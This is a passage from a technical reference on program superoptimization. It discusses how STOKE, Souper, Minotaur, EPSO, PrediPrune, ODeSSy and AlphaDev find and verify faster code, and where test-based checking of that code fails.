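This makes the proof for the Montgomery kernel puzzling. Write the two numbers as a = a₁ × 2^32 + a₀ and b = b₁ × 2^32 + b₀. The four-part method works because

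a × b = a₁b₁ × 2^64 + (a₁b₀ + a₀b₁) × 2^32 + a₀b₀

and this is a fact about multiplication in particular. If M is an arbitrary function, nothing connects M(a, b) with M(a₁, b₁) and the other three. The solver could set M(a, b) to 7 and the others to 0, and report a counterexample that no real processor would ever produce. A validator with only the rule that Schkufza and colleagues describe should have rejected the kernel, yet they report that STOKE verified it automatically against the original code.

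They do not explain how. Later versions of STOKE add a few special-purpose axioms about multiplication and division. An axiom that splits a wide product into four narrow ones would be enough, but the published descriptions don't list the axioms, so this is a guess.

Replacing multiplication with an uninterpreted function M can, by itself, make the solver reject a correct program but not accept a wrong one, since a proof that works for every possible M also works for real multiplication. An axiom narrows the possibilities for M, and if someone writes it down wrongly, the solver may accept a wrong program.

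### Results on small programs

Schkufza and colleagues tested STOKE on 28 programs: 25 from *Hacker's Delight*, a book of bit-manipulation tricks, plus the Montgomery kernel, a vector calculation and a linked list. Starting from LLVM's unoptimized code, STOKE generally matched GCC and Intel's compiler at full optimization. It found a different algorithm for seven of the programs.

One of the seven cycles x through three values, turning a into b, b into c, and c into a. The book's code uses masks and exclusive-or operations to avoid jumps, which made sense on processors without conditional moves. GCC translated this literally into 15 instructions. STOKE found a five-instruction version that starts with c as the answer, replaces it with a if x equals c, and replaces it with b if x equals a. x86 processors have an instruction for "replace if equal", but neither compiler detected that the masks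 had the same effect.

On the vector calculation, STOKE used instructions that process four numbers at once, while both compilers handled them one at a time. However, a reader of *Stochastic program optimization* pointed out that the printed code does 16-bit arithmetic on 32-bit numbers.

The synthesis phase failed on three of the *Hacker's Delight* programs. One of them rounds a number up to the next power of two. A power of two has exactly one 1 bit, so a program that always returns 0 gets only one bit wrong per test, for a total cost of 32. Almost any partial version of the correct calculation gets more bits wrong. The search would accept an edit from the constant program to one with a cost of 132 only once in 22,000 times, and it would probably return to the constant program soon afterwards.

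The second program, which finds the next higher number with the same count of 1 bits, has the same weakness. The last program swaps two groups of bits within a number, and a slight variation on code that returns the input unchanged was nearly right. In all three cases, the optimization phase, which started from the original code, still did about as well as the compilers.

Schkufza and colleagues expect similar trouble with any long calculation that ends in a single yes or no. Synthesis works when the search can find a solution in parts and each part makes more output bits correct, but a one-bit output can't show partial progress.

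The running time of a successful search varies enormously. Koenig, Padon and Aiken (2021), in *Adaptive Restarts for Stochastic Synthesis*, found that the value of the cost function tends to stay on a plateau for a long time, then drop suddenly to the next. The times to a solution are often heavy-tailed, so a few very long runs account for much of the total. Restarting helps in such cases. If half of all runs finish within a minute and the rest take ten hours, the average run takes about five hours, but restarting every minute until a run succeeds takes about two minutes on average. Koenig and colleagues' method for deciding when to restart made synthesis about ten times faster than the simple algorithm in common use.

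The linked-list program, which walks through a list and doubles each number, showed a different limit. STOKE in 2013 could handle only loop-free code, so it optimized only the loop body. It replaced the multiplication with a shift and removed some memory traffic, as Bansal and Aiken's system had done. But its code still copied the current position to the stack and back on every pass, while GCC's code kept it in a register and was faster. STOKE could not do the same because the code just after the fragment reads the position from the stack. That makes the stack location a live output, so the check would reject any candidate that stopped writing to it.

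Later work extended STOKE to some loops, but most superoptimization research still dealt with short programs. According to *SuperCoder* (2025), a study of language models trained to optimize assembly code, earlier superoptimization datasets contained programs of at most 15 lines.

### Re-evaluations at Delft

In 2022, two bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology tested the public version of STOKE. Kowalewski (2022), in *Evaluating STOKE*, repeated four of the original experiments on a laptop, comparing the results with GCC 4.9 at `-O3`. The gains were smaller than in the original paper each time:

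| Program | GCC, seconds | STOKE, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle through three values | 2.52 | 1.23 |
| Count the 1 bits in a number | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Vector calculation | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Linked list | 3.80 | 3.79 |

The largest of these gains is not real, if the thesis prints the code correctly. The four instructions it lists for cycling through three values effectively just copy c into the return register, which is right when x equals b but wrong when x equals a or c. With random 32-bit inputs, x matches a or c about once in two billion tries, so a program that ignores both cases will pass practically any set of random tests. Bansal and Aiken ran into the same problem in 2006.

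Kowalewski also tried STOKE on seven new programs. One became faster, three became slower, and one crashed. The program that crashed was part of a solution to the travelling salesman problem, and its new code had passed all of STOKE's tests. For the remaining two, both with loops, STOKE found nothing in about 24 hours. The times in the thesis's table contradict the text for two of the seven programs, but in opposite directions, so the counts are the same either way.

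The one new program that became faster reads three elements of an array and combines them. Its printed code is wrong too. The last instruction moves the answer into the return register only if the lowest byte of the array's address contains an odd number of 1 bits, and otherwise the function returns one of its inputs. Tests that always put the array at the same address could easily miss this. The comparison is also doubtful, because the code the thesis labels as GCC's optimized output stores every argument on the stack and reads it back, as unoptimized code does.

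Schaap (2022), in *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, tested STOKE on floating-point programs and found many cases where it failed to beat GCC. Schaap's poster reports a 1.08% reduction in running time for a program that searches for a root of a cubic polynomial. Allowing STOKE to make small rounding errors should have given it more freedom, but it produced slower code. For a loop that adds up evenly spaced numbers, STOKE missed the well-known formula that replaces the loop and returned a program that malfunctioned on a specific input. Its version of signum returned 1 for an input of 0, a value included in Massalin's first three hand-picked tests for signum 35 years earlier.

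These are small studies by newcomers to a tool with many settings, and Kowalewski says a more experienced user might have found better ones. The slowdowns are therefore weak evidence about what stochastic search can do. The wrong programs are stronger evidence of the limits of testing, because passing a finite set of random tests doesn't prove a program correct, whatever the search settings.

According to its documentation, STOKE is a research prototype that isn't ready for production and that nobody is actively developing. The documentation lists successes with straight-line code, floating-point code that tolerates some error, and loops under special compilation requirements, but says that users can't yet expect STOKE to improve an ordinary loop that GCC or LLVM has already optimized. The validator covers only some of the processor's instructions, though an option can restrict the search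 to those. In the abstract for a 2021 talk at PLDI, a programming languages conference, Aiken recalls that the project began with the simple idea of finding programs by random search. The increasingly hard problems that followed were mostly in verification.

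## Deriving compiler rewrites with a solver: Souper

STOKE uses its solver only after a random search has found a program that passes the tests. Souper, a superoptimizer for LLVM, uses a solver both to find the program and to check it. It treats the replacement as an unknown, like x in an equation, and the solver finds instructions and constants that fit. Peter Collingbourne wrote the first version at Google, and *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that grew out of it.

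Souper works on LLVM IR, before the compiler chooses machine instructions, so it can't exploit special processor instructions the way STOKE did for the Montgomery kernel. But later compiler stages can build on its results. For example, if Souper shows that a condition is always false, they can delete the branch that depends on it and any calculation that only that branch needed.

### Collecting a fragment and the facts around it

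Souper scans a program for instructions that produce an integer, including the one-bit integers that represent true and false. It makes each such instruction the root of a fragment, then follows the data backwards to the instructions that computed the root's operands, the instructions that computed theirs, and so on. The instructions in a fragment can therefore be far apart in the program, whereas Bansal and Aiken's system took adjacent instructions.

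The walk backwards stops at anything Souper can't describe to the solver, such as a value from another function, a load from memory, or a floating-point or vector instruction. Souper treats each of these as an unknown that may hold any value. This can make it miss an optimization but can't cause it to accept a wrong one, as with STOKE's treatment of multiplication. Souper also never includes the same point in a loop twice in one fragment, since an instruction may give a different result on each pass.

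On its way back, Souper passes the branches that the program must have taken to reach the root. It records what each branch reveals as a path condition, a kind of precondition. The first example that Sasnauskas and colleagues give has three 64-bit inputs, a, x and y:

```
i = (a equals x)
j = (a differs from y)
r = i and j            the value to improve
```

This fragment does not simplify on its own. Replacing r with i would save a comparison, but the result would be wrong when all three numbers are equal. For a = x = y = 5, i is true and r is false.

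If the fragment runs only after a branch has established that x is less than y, that path condition rules out the counterexample, which needs x and y to be equal. If a equals x, then a is less than y and so differs from it, which means that j is true whenever i is. Souper replaces r with i, and the second comparison and the "and" are no longer needed.

Programs contain many tests that an earlier branch has already settled. In *Souper Results 2*, Regehr had LLVM compile a set of benchmark programs and counted how often it ran each rewrite that Souper had found in LLVM's own code. The most frequent, at about 286 million times, involved a test of whether the lowest three bits of a number were zero, after a branch had established that the lowest four were zero.

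Facts are harder to keep where branches rejoin. Sasnauskas and colleagues give a function that looks at the remainder of a divided by 4. It adds 3 to a if the remainder is 0, adds 2 if it is 1, adds 1 if it is 2, and otherwise leaves a alone. It then returns the last two bits of a, which are always 11 in binary, or 3 in decimal. No single path condition proves this, because the program may have arrived by any of four routes. Souper attaches facts to routes, such as "if the value came from the first case, the remainder was 0". With a fact for every route, the solver can replace the calculation with the constant 3.

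### Asking the solver for a program

Let f be the fragment, and let K(x) mean that the path conditions hold for the input x. Let p be a description of a candidate: which instructions it contains, how they connect and which constants they use. Write g_p for the program that p describes. To check one candidate, Souper asks the solver a question of the kind that PyPy's tutorial used:

is there an x for which K(x) is true and g_p(x) ≠ f(x)?

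Synthesis leaves p open as well:

∃p ∀x: if K(x) is true, then g_p(x) = f(x).

In words, there is a description p such that, for every permitted input x, the program gives the same result as the fragment. (Where the fragment's result is undefined, the candidate need only refine it.)

When a query in this exists-forall form succeeds, the solver answers "sat" and gives the constants that make the statement true. An ordinary equivalence proof ends in "unsat", which comes with no values. Regehr's *Early Superoptimizer Results* illustrates this advantage with a small program that uses the solver Z3 to look for a way to multiply any 32-bit number i by a given constant with three shifts and two additions. For 28, the solver finds shifts by 4, 3 and 2 places, because 16 + 8 + 4 = 28. For 29, it finds no solution, because 29 = 16 + 8 + 4 + 1 needs four powers of two.

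The first version of Souper did not need the trick, because its only candidates were "true" and "false", which it could check with two ordinary queries per fragment. Extending that method to 32-bit constants would have taken up to four billion queries per fragment, so Souper began using the solver to find the constant. Later versions also used the solver to find instructions.

A constant can replace a value only if the path conditions leave one possibility. Sasnauskas and colleagues tested this on an equation from number theory, y² = x³ + k, restricted to numbers that fit in 32 bits. With k = 1, Souper finds no constant for x or y, because x = 0, y = 1 and x = 2, y = 3 are both solutions. For another k it finds the only solution, x = 1011 and y = 32146. (The paper prints this k as 785, but the numbers fit 985.)

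### Counterexample-guided synthesis, round by round

The full question is very hard for a solver because it includes "for every x". Souper splits it up with counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), using an improved version of an algorithm that Gulwani and colleagues published in 2011. One query looks for a program that is right on a few inputs. A second checks whether that program is right on all inputs. If it isn't, the solver supplies an input on which the program fails, and the next program must be right on that input too.

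An outer loop limits how many new instructions a replacement may add. Souper first allows none, so the replacement must be a constant or a value that the fragment already contains, like i in the example above. If no such replacement exists, Souper allows one new instruction, then two, and so on.

The shift example from the start of this reference shows both loops at work. (Souper found this very rewrite in code from the Windows kernel.) The fragment shifts an unsigned 8-bit number x right by 3 places and tests whether the result is 0. Suppose the search begins with the single input x = 0, for which the answer is "true". The solver is free to choose any proposal that fits and any input that fails, so this is one possible run:

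| Round | New instructions allowed | Proposal | Failing input | Right answer there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | true | 200 | false |
| 2 | 1 | x = 0 | 5 | true |
| 3 | 1 | x < 100 | 50 | false |
| 4 | 1 | x < 6 | 7 | true |
| 5 | 1 | x < 20 | 8 | false |
| 6 | 1 | x < 8 | none | |

After round 1, no constant can be right for both 0 and 200, so the solver finds no replacement with zero instructions, and Souper allows one instruction. After round 5, the proposal must be true at 7 and false at 8, so the limit must be 8. The input 200 also rules out the signed version of "x < 8".

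STOKE also keeps its counterexamples, but it uses them to score programs that are mostly wrong. CEGIS uses them as constraints, so every proposal is right on all the inputs seen so far, and a failing input usually eliminates many programs besides the one that produced it. CEGIS is not guaranteed to be fast, since a solver that went from "x < 100" to "x < 99" to "x < 98" would do no better than trying every constant in turn. Sasnauskas and colleagues acknowledge this worst case but report that the method performs well in practice.

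Checking a finished rewrite is much simpler than synthesizing one. The synthesizer has to encode every way of connecting the instructions, add conversions between numbers of different widths, and reconstruct the program from the solver's answer. A bug in any of these steps could produce a wrong program. The equivalence checker takes two fixed programs and searches for an input that distinguishes them. Sasnauskas and colleagues have more confidence in this checker and can run every synthesized rewrite through it. They also suggest using it on rewrites from an untrusted solver or organization. But the synthesizer and the checker share their description of the instructions, so an error there could go undetected.

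### What Souper misses

Souper's language has 51 instructions, all for integers, and Souper doesn't optimize floating-point or vector code. It also has no model of memory, so it couldn't have removed the memory traffic from STOKE's linked-list program. By default, it skips any fragment whose written description exceeds one kilobyte, because very large fragments made the software that prepares the queries extremely slow.

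Souper also has difficulty synthesizing long replacements. Sasnauskas and colleagues confirmed that it could synthesize 18 of 25 programs from *Hacker's Delight*, the book that supplied most of STOKE's benchmarks. They had left out programs that needed too many instructions or had no direct translation into Souper's language. When the solver reaches its time limit, the original code stays.

Souper's rewrites are also limited to particular constants and integer widths. For any c, inverting all the bits of x and then adding c gives the same result as (c − 1) − x. Optgen, a superoptimizer from 2015, can produce this as one general rule, but Souper has to find it separately for each value of c and each integer width in the program.

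As a result, Souper's lists of discoveries are repetitive. In an early build of LLVM, Regehr counted about 7,000 distinct rewrites. Removing irrelevant instructions and conditions reduced them to about 4,000. LLVM lacked about 1,500 of these, many of which a single compiler rule could cover. Liao and colleagues note the same limitation in Souper and its successor Minotaur, and use language models to turn specific rewrites into general rules.

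### Build times and the cache

Souper can run separately to look for missing optimizations, or inside the compiler to improve code during an ordinary build. For the second use, Sasnauskas and colleagues let it replace calculations only with constants, which nearly always helps. A shorter sequence of instructions may not help, because if other parts of the program still need intermediate results from the old sequence, the compiler has to keep both.

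When Souper compiled LLVM itself, it found about 7,900 distinct optimizations and applied them 85,000 times. First builds with Souper were often 5 to 25 times slower than normal optimized builds. Later builds were much faster because Souper stores its results in a database and looks up any fragment it has already processed.

| Code | Build without Souper | First build with Souper | Build with a full cache |
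|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM and Clang, nearly 3 million lines | 13 min | 88 min | 14 min |
| SPEC 2006 integer benchmarks | 1 min 5 s | 26 min | 2 min 15 s |

The cache stores failed searches as well as successful ones, and failures are far more common. In the SPEC programs, Souper examined about 126,000 distinct fragments and found 898 optimizations. Many searches end only when the solver runs out of time, and Souper would repeat them on every build if it didn't store the failures.

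Sasnauskas and colleagues also simulated a programmer rebuilding LLVM, without Clang, every morning for a month. The first build took about 86 minutes, compared with just over eight without Souper. After that, Souper added a little over a minute to each day's build on average, even though LLVM's developers kept changing the code. When Souper tried to optimize only true-or-false values, a build with a full cache could be faster than one without Souper, because the compiler had less code left to process.

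Souper's cache saves time by skipping the solver, so it becomes part of the trusted base. A stored rewrite is only as reliable as the version of Souper that proved it. According to Souper's documentation, the cache does not track versions, and users should delete it whenever they upgrade. Otherwise, they could keep using a rewrite that the new version would reject.

### Minotaur: vector code and memory

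*Minotaur* (Liu, Mada and Regehr, 2023) extended the approach to code that Souper ignores, including vector instructions, which process many numbers at once, floating-point arithmetic and some uses of memory. In one example, a loop from the compression program gzip replaces dots in a file name with underscores, working backwards from the end. LLVM had turned the loop into vector code that reversed 32 characters, compared each with a dot, and reversed the 32 answers. Minotaur removed both reversals, which reduced this part from 13 internal processor operations to 3.

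Minotaur divides the search differently from Souper. It lists possible instruction sequences itself, starting with those it estimates to be fastest, but leaves their constants blank. The solver then looks for constants that make each sequence correct, because trying every value of one 64-bit constant would take 2^64 checks. Liu and colleagues didn't have the solver choose the instructions too because that would make its queries harder, and queries about division, floating-point numbers or memory are already hard.

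Including more surrounding code can expose more optimizations, but it can also make the solver time out. Suppose a program divides x by y, inverts all the bits of the result, and inverts them again. If Minotaur includes only the last inversion, there is nothing to improve. If it also includes the first, the two cancel out. Going back one more step adds a 64-bit division, which doesn't help the rewrite and may cause a timeout. In tests on 2,386 functions, the number of optimizations rose until Minotaur went back six steps, then fell because of timeouts. Liu and colleagues chose four steps to limit compilation time.

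Minotaur sped up the benchmarks for GMP, a library for calculating with very large numbers, by an average of 7.3% on an Intel processor and 6.5% on an AMD one. These figures are for GMP's portable C code. Minotaur can't read the faster handwritten assembly that GMP also has for several processors. On Intel, the average speedup was 1.5% for the SPEC 2017 benchmarks and 2.2% for libYUV, an image library that Google's engineers had already tuned heavily. About 6% of the libYUV tests became slower, because Minotaur evaluates each rewrite separately and doesn't predict how several will interact.

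Minotaur's first build of the SPEC programs took 2,337 minutes, or about 39 hours, on a 20-core machine, compared with 3 minutes for Clang alone. With a full cache, Minotaur was only 3% slower than Clang.

Minotaur has no learned part. Alive2, the refinement checker that Lopes and Regehr describe, must prove each rewrite correct before Minotaur applies it. Alive2 didn't originally cover Intel's special vector instructions, so Liu and colleagues wrote descriptions of 165 of them. They tested these descriptions against the real instructions on random inputs, and found and fixed 11 errors. Such an error could have let Alive2 accept a wrong rewrite.

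### EPSO: reusable rules for the Linux kernel

*EPSO* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies superoptimization to eBPF programs, which are small programs that run inside the Linux kernel for jobs such as filtering network traffic. Before the kernel loads a program, a verifier rejects it if it is too long or if the verifier can't establish that it is safe. Shortening a program can therefore make the difference between the kernel rejecting it and running it.

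EPSO tries every one-instruction program, then longer ones, and runs them on test inputs. It discards a partial program that can't be completed within the length limit, such as one with three registers still wrong and only two instructions left. A candidate that passes the tests must then satisfy the kernel's safety rules and be proved equivalent to the reference program by a solver. If the solver finds a counterexample, EPSO adds it to the tests, as in CEGIS.

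The safety check is necessary because the kernel may still reject equivalent code. Two adjacent one-byte writes have the same effect as a single two-byte write, but the verifier rejects the two-byte write if its address isn't a multiple of two.

EPSO found 795 rewrite rules. One replaces two 32-bit loads, a shift and an "or" with a single 64-bit load if no later code needs the first half on its own. To make rules reusable, EPSO replaces register names with placeholders and records memory positions relative to each other. Unlike Souper's cache, EPSO repeats the equivalence and safety checks every time it applies a rule, so a faulty rule or a bad match wastes time but doesn't let wrong code through.

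The programs were on average 24.37% smaller than Clang's output. Zhu and colleagues also report a 6.60% average reduction in running time, but they estimated it for six programs by adding up typical instruction times. One program had a reduction of 19.05%, and the other five averaged about 4%.

The rules carry over reasonably well to new code. Rules from a fifth of one benchmark collection achieved, on average, 75% of the size reduction that a full search did on the rest. EPSO's "learned" rules are stored results of earlier searches, and no part of it uses machine learning.

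### PrediPrune: a learned filter in front of the solver

Later versions of Souper list candidates one by one and send each to the solver, which rejects most of them. *PrediPrune* (Ishimwe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains a small neural network to discard unpromising candidates before they reach the solver. The network uses 14 measures of how a candidate compares with the original, such as the operations they share and the number of constants in each, and doesn't run the code. The solver Z3 labeled 641,758 candidates for the training data, of which only 8.3% were correct.

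The solver still checks every candidate that the network keeps, so the network affects which candidates Souper tries but not whether the output is correct. The network's mistakes can waste solver time on wrong candidates or make Souper miss an optimization by discarding a correct one.

Users can therefore set the filter based only on how much time they are willing to spend. Ishimwe and colleagues set it to discard a candidate only if the network's estimate of its chance of being correct was below 1 in 10,000. In testing, this setting kept 99% of the correct candidates and about 60% of the wrong ones.

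They compared the filter with Dataflow, an existing method that eliminates candidates by logical analysis, on a sample of up to 2,000 fragments from each SPEC 2017 program. These are the results without a cache:

| Filter | Hours | Fragments improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 654 | 1,042 |
| PrediPrune | 627 | 948 |
| Dataflow | 363 | 1,087 |
| Both | 320 | 963 |

Dataflow accounts for most of the time saved. It also increased the number of improved fragments, probably because Souper spent less of its five minutes per fragment on hopeless candidates. Adding PrediPrune saved another 12% of the time but lost 11% of the improvements. The estimated reduction in instruction cost was 42% with or without PrediPrune, which suggests the lost improvements were mostly small. But that estimate comes from Souper's cost formula, and Ishimwe and colleagues did not time the resulting programs in this comparison.

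### Keeping the proofs and dropping the synthesis

Google archived Souper's repository on 30 October 2025, making it read-only. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha, 2026) proposes using a solver in a compiler without synthesizing any programs. The paper argues that superoptimizers are slow because they have to query the solver about every candidate. Its system, ODeSSy, uses the solver only to check whether the program can ever reach a given point. If the solver proves that it can't, the compiler deletes the branch leading there. If the solver finds a way to reach that point or runs out of time, the compiler leaves the branch in place.

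ODeSSy applies this question to safety checks, such as those that stop a program before it reads past the end of an array. In a Swift program that computes SHA-256 hashes, a loop counts t from 16 to 63 and reads element t − 16 of a 64-element array. The position is at most 47, so the check can never fail, but LLVM keeps it. One part of LLVM has the range of t and another has the length of the array, but no part combines the two facts, as a solver can.

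Removing safety checks made a matrix multiplication in Julia 3.78 times faster, largely because the compiler could then apply other optimizations to the loop. ODeSSy removed more safety checks than Souper did, in much less time. It has no learned part, and its main task is close to that of the first version of Souper, which was to determine whether a condition in the program is always true or always false.

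Some checks are unnecessary only for ordinary inputs. For these, the solver looks for a condition that is quick to test and makes every check in a loop redundant. ODeSSy uses this condition to guard a copy of the loop without checks, as in Ye and colleagues' guarded replacements. The program tests the condition only once, before the loop. This optimization made a Julia compression program 4.01 times faster.

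## Testing every ordering of the input: AlphaDev's sorting routines

STOKE and Souper use a solver for the final check because a candidate can pass many tests and still be wrong. But a sorting routine that only compares and copies numbers has so few distinct cases that a computer can test them all, and passing every test proves the routine correct. AlphaDev, which Google DeepMind announced in 2023, found shorter sorting routines this way, without a solver.

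AlphaDev's best-known routines sort three, four or five numbers. Library functions usually sort a long list by repeatedly splitting it into small pieces and calling a short routine on each one, so the short routine runs very often.

### The assembly game

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a single-player game. The program starts empty, and each move appends one instruction. The instruction can copy a number between memory and a register, compare two registers, or copy one register to another only if the last comparison had a certain result. After each move, the unfinished program runs on a set of test inputs. The reward combines a score for correct outputs with a penalty for either the program's length or its measured running time.

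AlphaDev plays this game with a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go. A neural network reads the instructions so far and the contents of the registers and memory for the test inputs. It estimates which instructions are worth trying and how well the game is likely to end. A tree search uses these estimates to look ahead, and the finished games become training data for the network. Training took two days at most.

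In branchless code, length is a good substitute for running time because every instruction runs on every input. Mankowitz and colleagues measured a correlation of at least 0.98 between length and running time for routines that sort three to seven numbers. In routines with branches, the correlation weakened and eventually became negative, so they rewarded measured running time for those routines.

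AlphaDev started without any example programs, but six hand-written rules removed illegal or pointless moves, such as reading a register before anything had written to it or making two comparisons in a row.

### Why 13 tests are enough for three numbers

A program that only copies numbers and compares them with each other takes the same steps on 5, 9, 7 as on −40, 1000, 3, because in both inputs the first number is the smallest and the second is the largest. The first comparison has the same result in both runs, so the program makes the same copies. Each register then holds a number from the same original position in both runs, so the next comparison also has the same result, and so on to the end. If the program sorts 5, 9, 7, it also sorts −40, 1000, 3 and every other input with that ordering.

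One test for each ordering is therefore enough. Three different numbers can come in 6 orders. If exactly two are equal, the third can be in any of three positions and can be larger or smaller than the pair, which gives another 6. The case where all three are equal makes 13. Three 32-bit numbers have 2^96 possible combinations, or about 8 × 10^28, and these 13 tests cover all of them.

For n numbers, the count is

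Σ S(n, k) × k!, summed over k from 1 to n

where S(n, k) is the number of ways to divide n positions into k groups of equal numbers, and k! is the number of ways to order the groups. For four numbers, this gives 1 + 14 + 36 + 24 = 75.

| Numbers to sort | Orderings, including ties |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13 |
| 4 | 75 |
| 5 | 541 |
| 6 | 4,683 |
| 7 | 47,293 |

The argument also works for code with branches, as long as the jumps depend only on such comparisons and on the length of the list. It fails if the program does arithmetic on the numbers or compares them with a constant. For example, a routine could pass all 13 tests and still misbehave whenever the first number is 1,000,003.

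The tests must include ties. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, search for the same kind of program but argue that the n! orders of n different numbers are enough, since it doesn't matter which of two equal numbers comes first. That is true of the output, but a program can still mishandle a tie on the way there. Here is one for two numbers, in registers r1 and r2, with s as a spare register. The first register named on each line is the one that an instruction may overwrite:

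```
cmp   r1, r2    compare the two numbers
cmovl s, r1     if r1 was smaller, copy r1 to s
cmovg s, r2     if r1 was larger, copy r2 to s
cmovg r2, r1    if r1 was larger, copy r1 to r2
mov   r1, s     copy s to r1
```

This program sorts both 1, 2 and 2, 1. But on 1, 1 neither condition holds, so nothing writes to s before the last line copies it to r1. If s started at 0, the result is 0, 1. AlphaDev's rules forbid reading a register before it is written, but longer programs can still have this problem because s could hold an old copy of a third number.

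### Testing with only zeros and ones

Running 4,683 tests after every move slowed AlphaDev's training considerably, and larger sorts slowed it even more. Mankowitz and colleagues therefore adapted a shortcut from the theory of sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparators, each of which takes the numbers in two given positions and puts the smaller one first. The zero-one principle states that if a network sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s, it sorts every sequence of numbers. Checking a network for six numbers this way takes 2^6 = 64 tests.

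To see why, suppose a network makes a mistake on some input, putting y in an output position that should hold z. Now suppose every input number is replaced with 1 if it is at least as large as the larger of y and z, and with 0 otherwise. A comparator outputs a minimum and a maximum, and replacing the numbers before or after that step gives the same result. The network's new output is therefore its original output with the same replacement applied, and that position is still wrong. Any network that makes a mistake on ordinary numbers thus also makes one on some sequence of 0s and 1s.

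A sorting network that sorts every input made of 0s and 1s sorts every other input too (the zero-one principle). This principle fails for machine code, which compares values in one instruction and copies them in another. The supplement to the AlphaDev paper gives a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences of four 0s and 1s but turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4.

This program chooses its first output incorrectly. It compares the third number with the larger of the second and fourth. If the third is at least as large, the program outputs the smallest of the other three numbers; otherwise it outputs the third. For 1, 1, 1, 0, it compares 1 with 1 and correctly outputs the 0. For 4, 3, 2, 1, it compares 2 with 3, outputs the 2, and loses the 1. Replacing 4, 3, 2, 1 with 1, 1, 1, 0 created a tie that happened to produce the right answer.

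Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the principle still holds if every conditional copy meets a condition. Let u and v be the two values in the last comparison, and let p and q be the values in the copy's source and destination just before the copy runs.

| The copy happens if | Required for every input |
|---|---|
| u < v | when u < v, both p and q lie between u and v |
| u ≥ v | when u < v, both p and q lie between u and v |
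| u > v | when u > v, both p and q lie between v and u |
| u ≤ v | when u > v, both p and q lie between v and u |

Replacing numbers with 0s and 1s can turn u < v into a tie but can't reverse it, so the only danger is that the tie changes whether a copy happens. If p and q lie between u and v, inclusive, any replacement that makes u and v equal also makes p and q equal to them, so the copy has no effect. With this condition, the original argument works again. The 26-instruction program breaks the condition on the input 4, 3, 2, 1, where u is 2, v is 3 and p is 1.

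Checking the condition on every ordering would save nothing, so a second theorem replaces that check with one that needs only 0s and 1s. Whenever u and v are equal, p and q must also equal them. AlphaDev can check this during the 64 runs it already needs. For eight numbers, testing takes 256 runs instead of 545,835. The restriction might exclude some good programs, according to the supplement, but the 17-instruction sort for three numbers listed there satisfies it.

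Ullrich and Hack write that the zero-one principle doesn't apply to instruction sets in which comparing and copying are separate, and they don't use it. They are right about the original principle, as the 26-instruction program shows. But the principle does apply to programs that satisfy the extra condition, a case their paper doesn't discuss.

### The swap move

The usual network for three numbers A, B and C has three comparators, which order B and C, then A and C, then A and B. The "AlphaDev swap move" replaces the last two, using the fact that B is already at most C.

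| Position | Last two comparators | Swap move | Comparators on 2, 3, 1 | Swap move on 2, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) | 1 | 2 |
| Second | max(min(A, C), B) | the same | 3 | 3 |
| Third | max(A, C) | the same | 2 | 2 |

If B is at most C, C can't be smaller than both A and B, so leaving C out of the minimum doesn't change the result. The last two columns show what happens when the precondition fails. With A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, the original comparators return 1, 3, 2, which is out of order but contains all three inputs. The swap move returns 2, 3, 2, which is missing the 1.

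The move saves one instruction. A comparator normally takes four instructions, which copy one number to a spare register, compare the two numbers, and make two conditional copies. When the third comparator starts, one register holds m = min(B, C) and another holds t = min(A, max(B, C)). The comparator has to put the smaller of t and m first. The standard code begins by copying t to a spare register, in case t is smaller.

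But another register still holds A. If t is smaller than m, it is also smaller than both B and C, so t must be A. That register therefore already contains the right value, and the copy is unnecessary. If t is not smaller than m, a conditional copy overwrites the register with m.

AlphaDev did not need to state the precondition that B is at most C, because its tests ran the whole routine, including the comparator that puts B and C in order. Anyone who uses the fragment alone has to state it. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, translated the published fragment into working assembly code, ran it alone on 3, 1, 2, and got 2, 1, 3. That translation works only if B is at least C, which reverses the precondition. The AlphaDev paper's formulas sort 3, 1, 2 correctly. The version in LLVM's C++ library has a comment stating that two of the three numbers must already be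 in order.

A similar "copy move" saves an instruction when sorting eight numbers. One step in the network computes max(B, min(A, C, D)), but earlier comparators guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so max(B, min(A, C)) gives the same result.

### How much shorter the routines are

In *Minimizing Sorting Networks at the Sub-Comparator Level*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2024) found that all of AlphaDev's fixed-length routines were standard sorting networks with some of the comparators' initial copies removed. They then wrote a program that uses an SMT solver to check, for each comparator in a network, whether a register already holds the value that the copy would put there.

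| Numbers to sort | Standard network | AlphaDev | Network with copies removed by solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 43 |
| 6 | 60 | 57 | 57 |
| 7 | 78 | 76 | 74 |
| 8 | 92 | 91 | 91 |

The solver saved two more instructions than AlphaDev in the routine for seven numbers, but one fewer in the routine for five. AlphaDev's five-number routine reuses a register that was loaded from memory, a technique that Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp's program doesn't consider. For six to eight numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues used a modified AlphaDev that relied on the zero-one tests and learned partly from correct but slower example programs.

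The solver-based method works on networks for up to 128 numbers. It is fast partly because of its own zero-one principle, which applies to one particular choice of register. When Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp let the program consider other registers, some removals that were wrong for ordinary numbers passed the check with 0s and 1s, but the full solver rejected them all.

The reductions were larger for routines that accept lists of different lengths. For lists of up to three, four and five numbers, AlphaDev's shortest programs had 21, 37 and 63 instructions, compared with 33, 66 and 115 for the human versions. The human version for up to four numbers checks the length and then calls a separate sorting network for two, three or four numbers. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three numbers whenever there are at least three. If there is a fourth, it inserts that number with a simplified routine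 that relies on the first three already being in order.

### A decoder tested on 80 inputs

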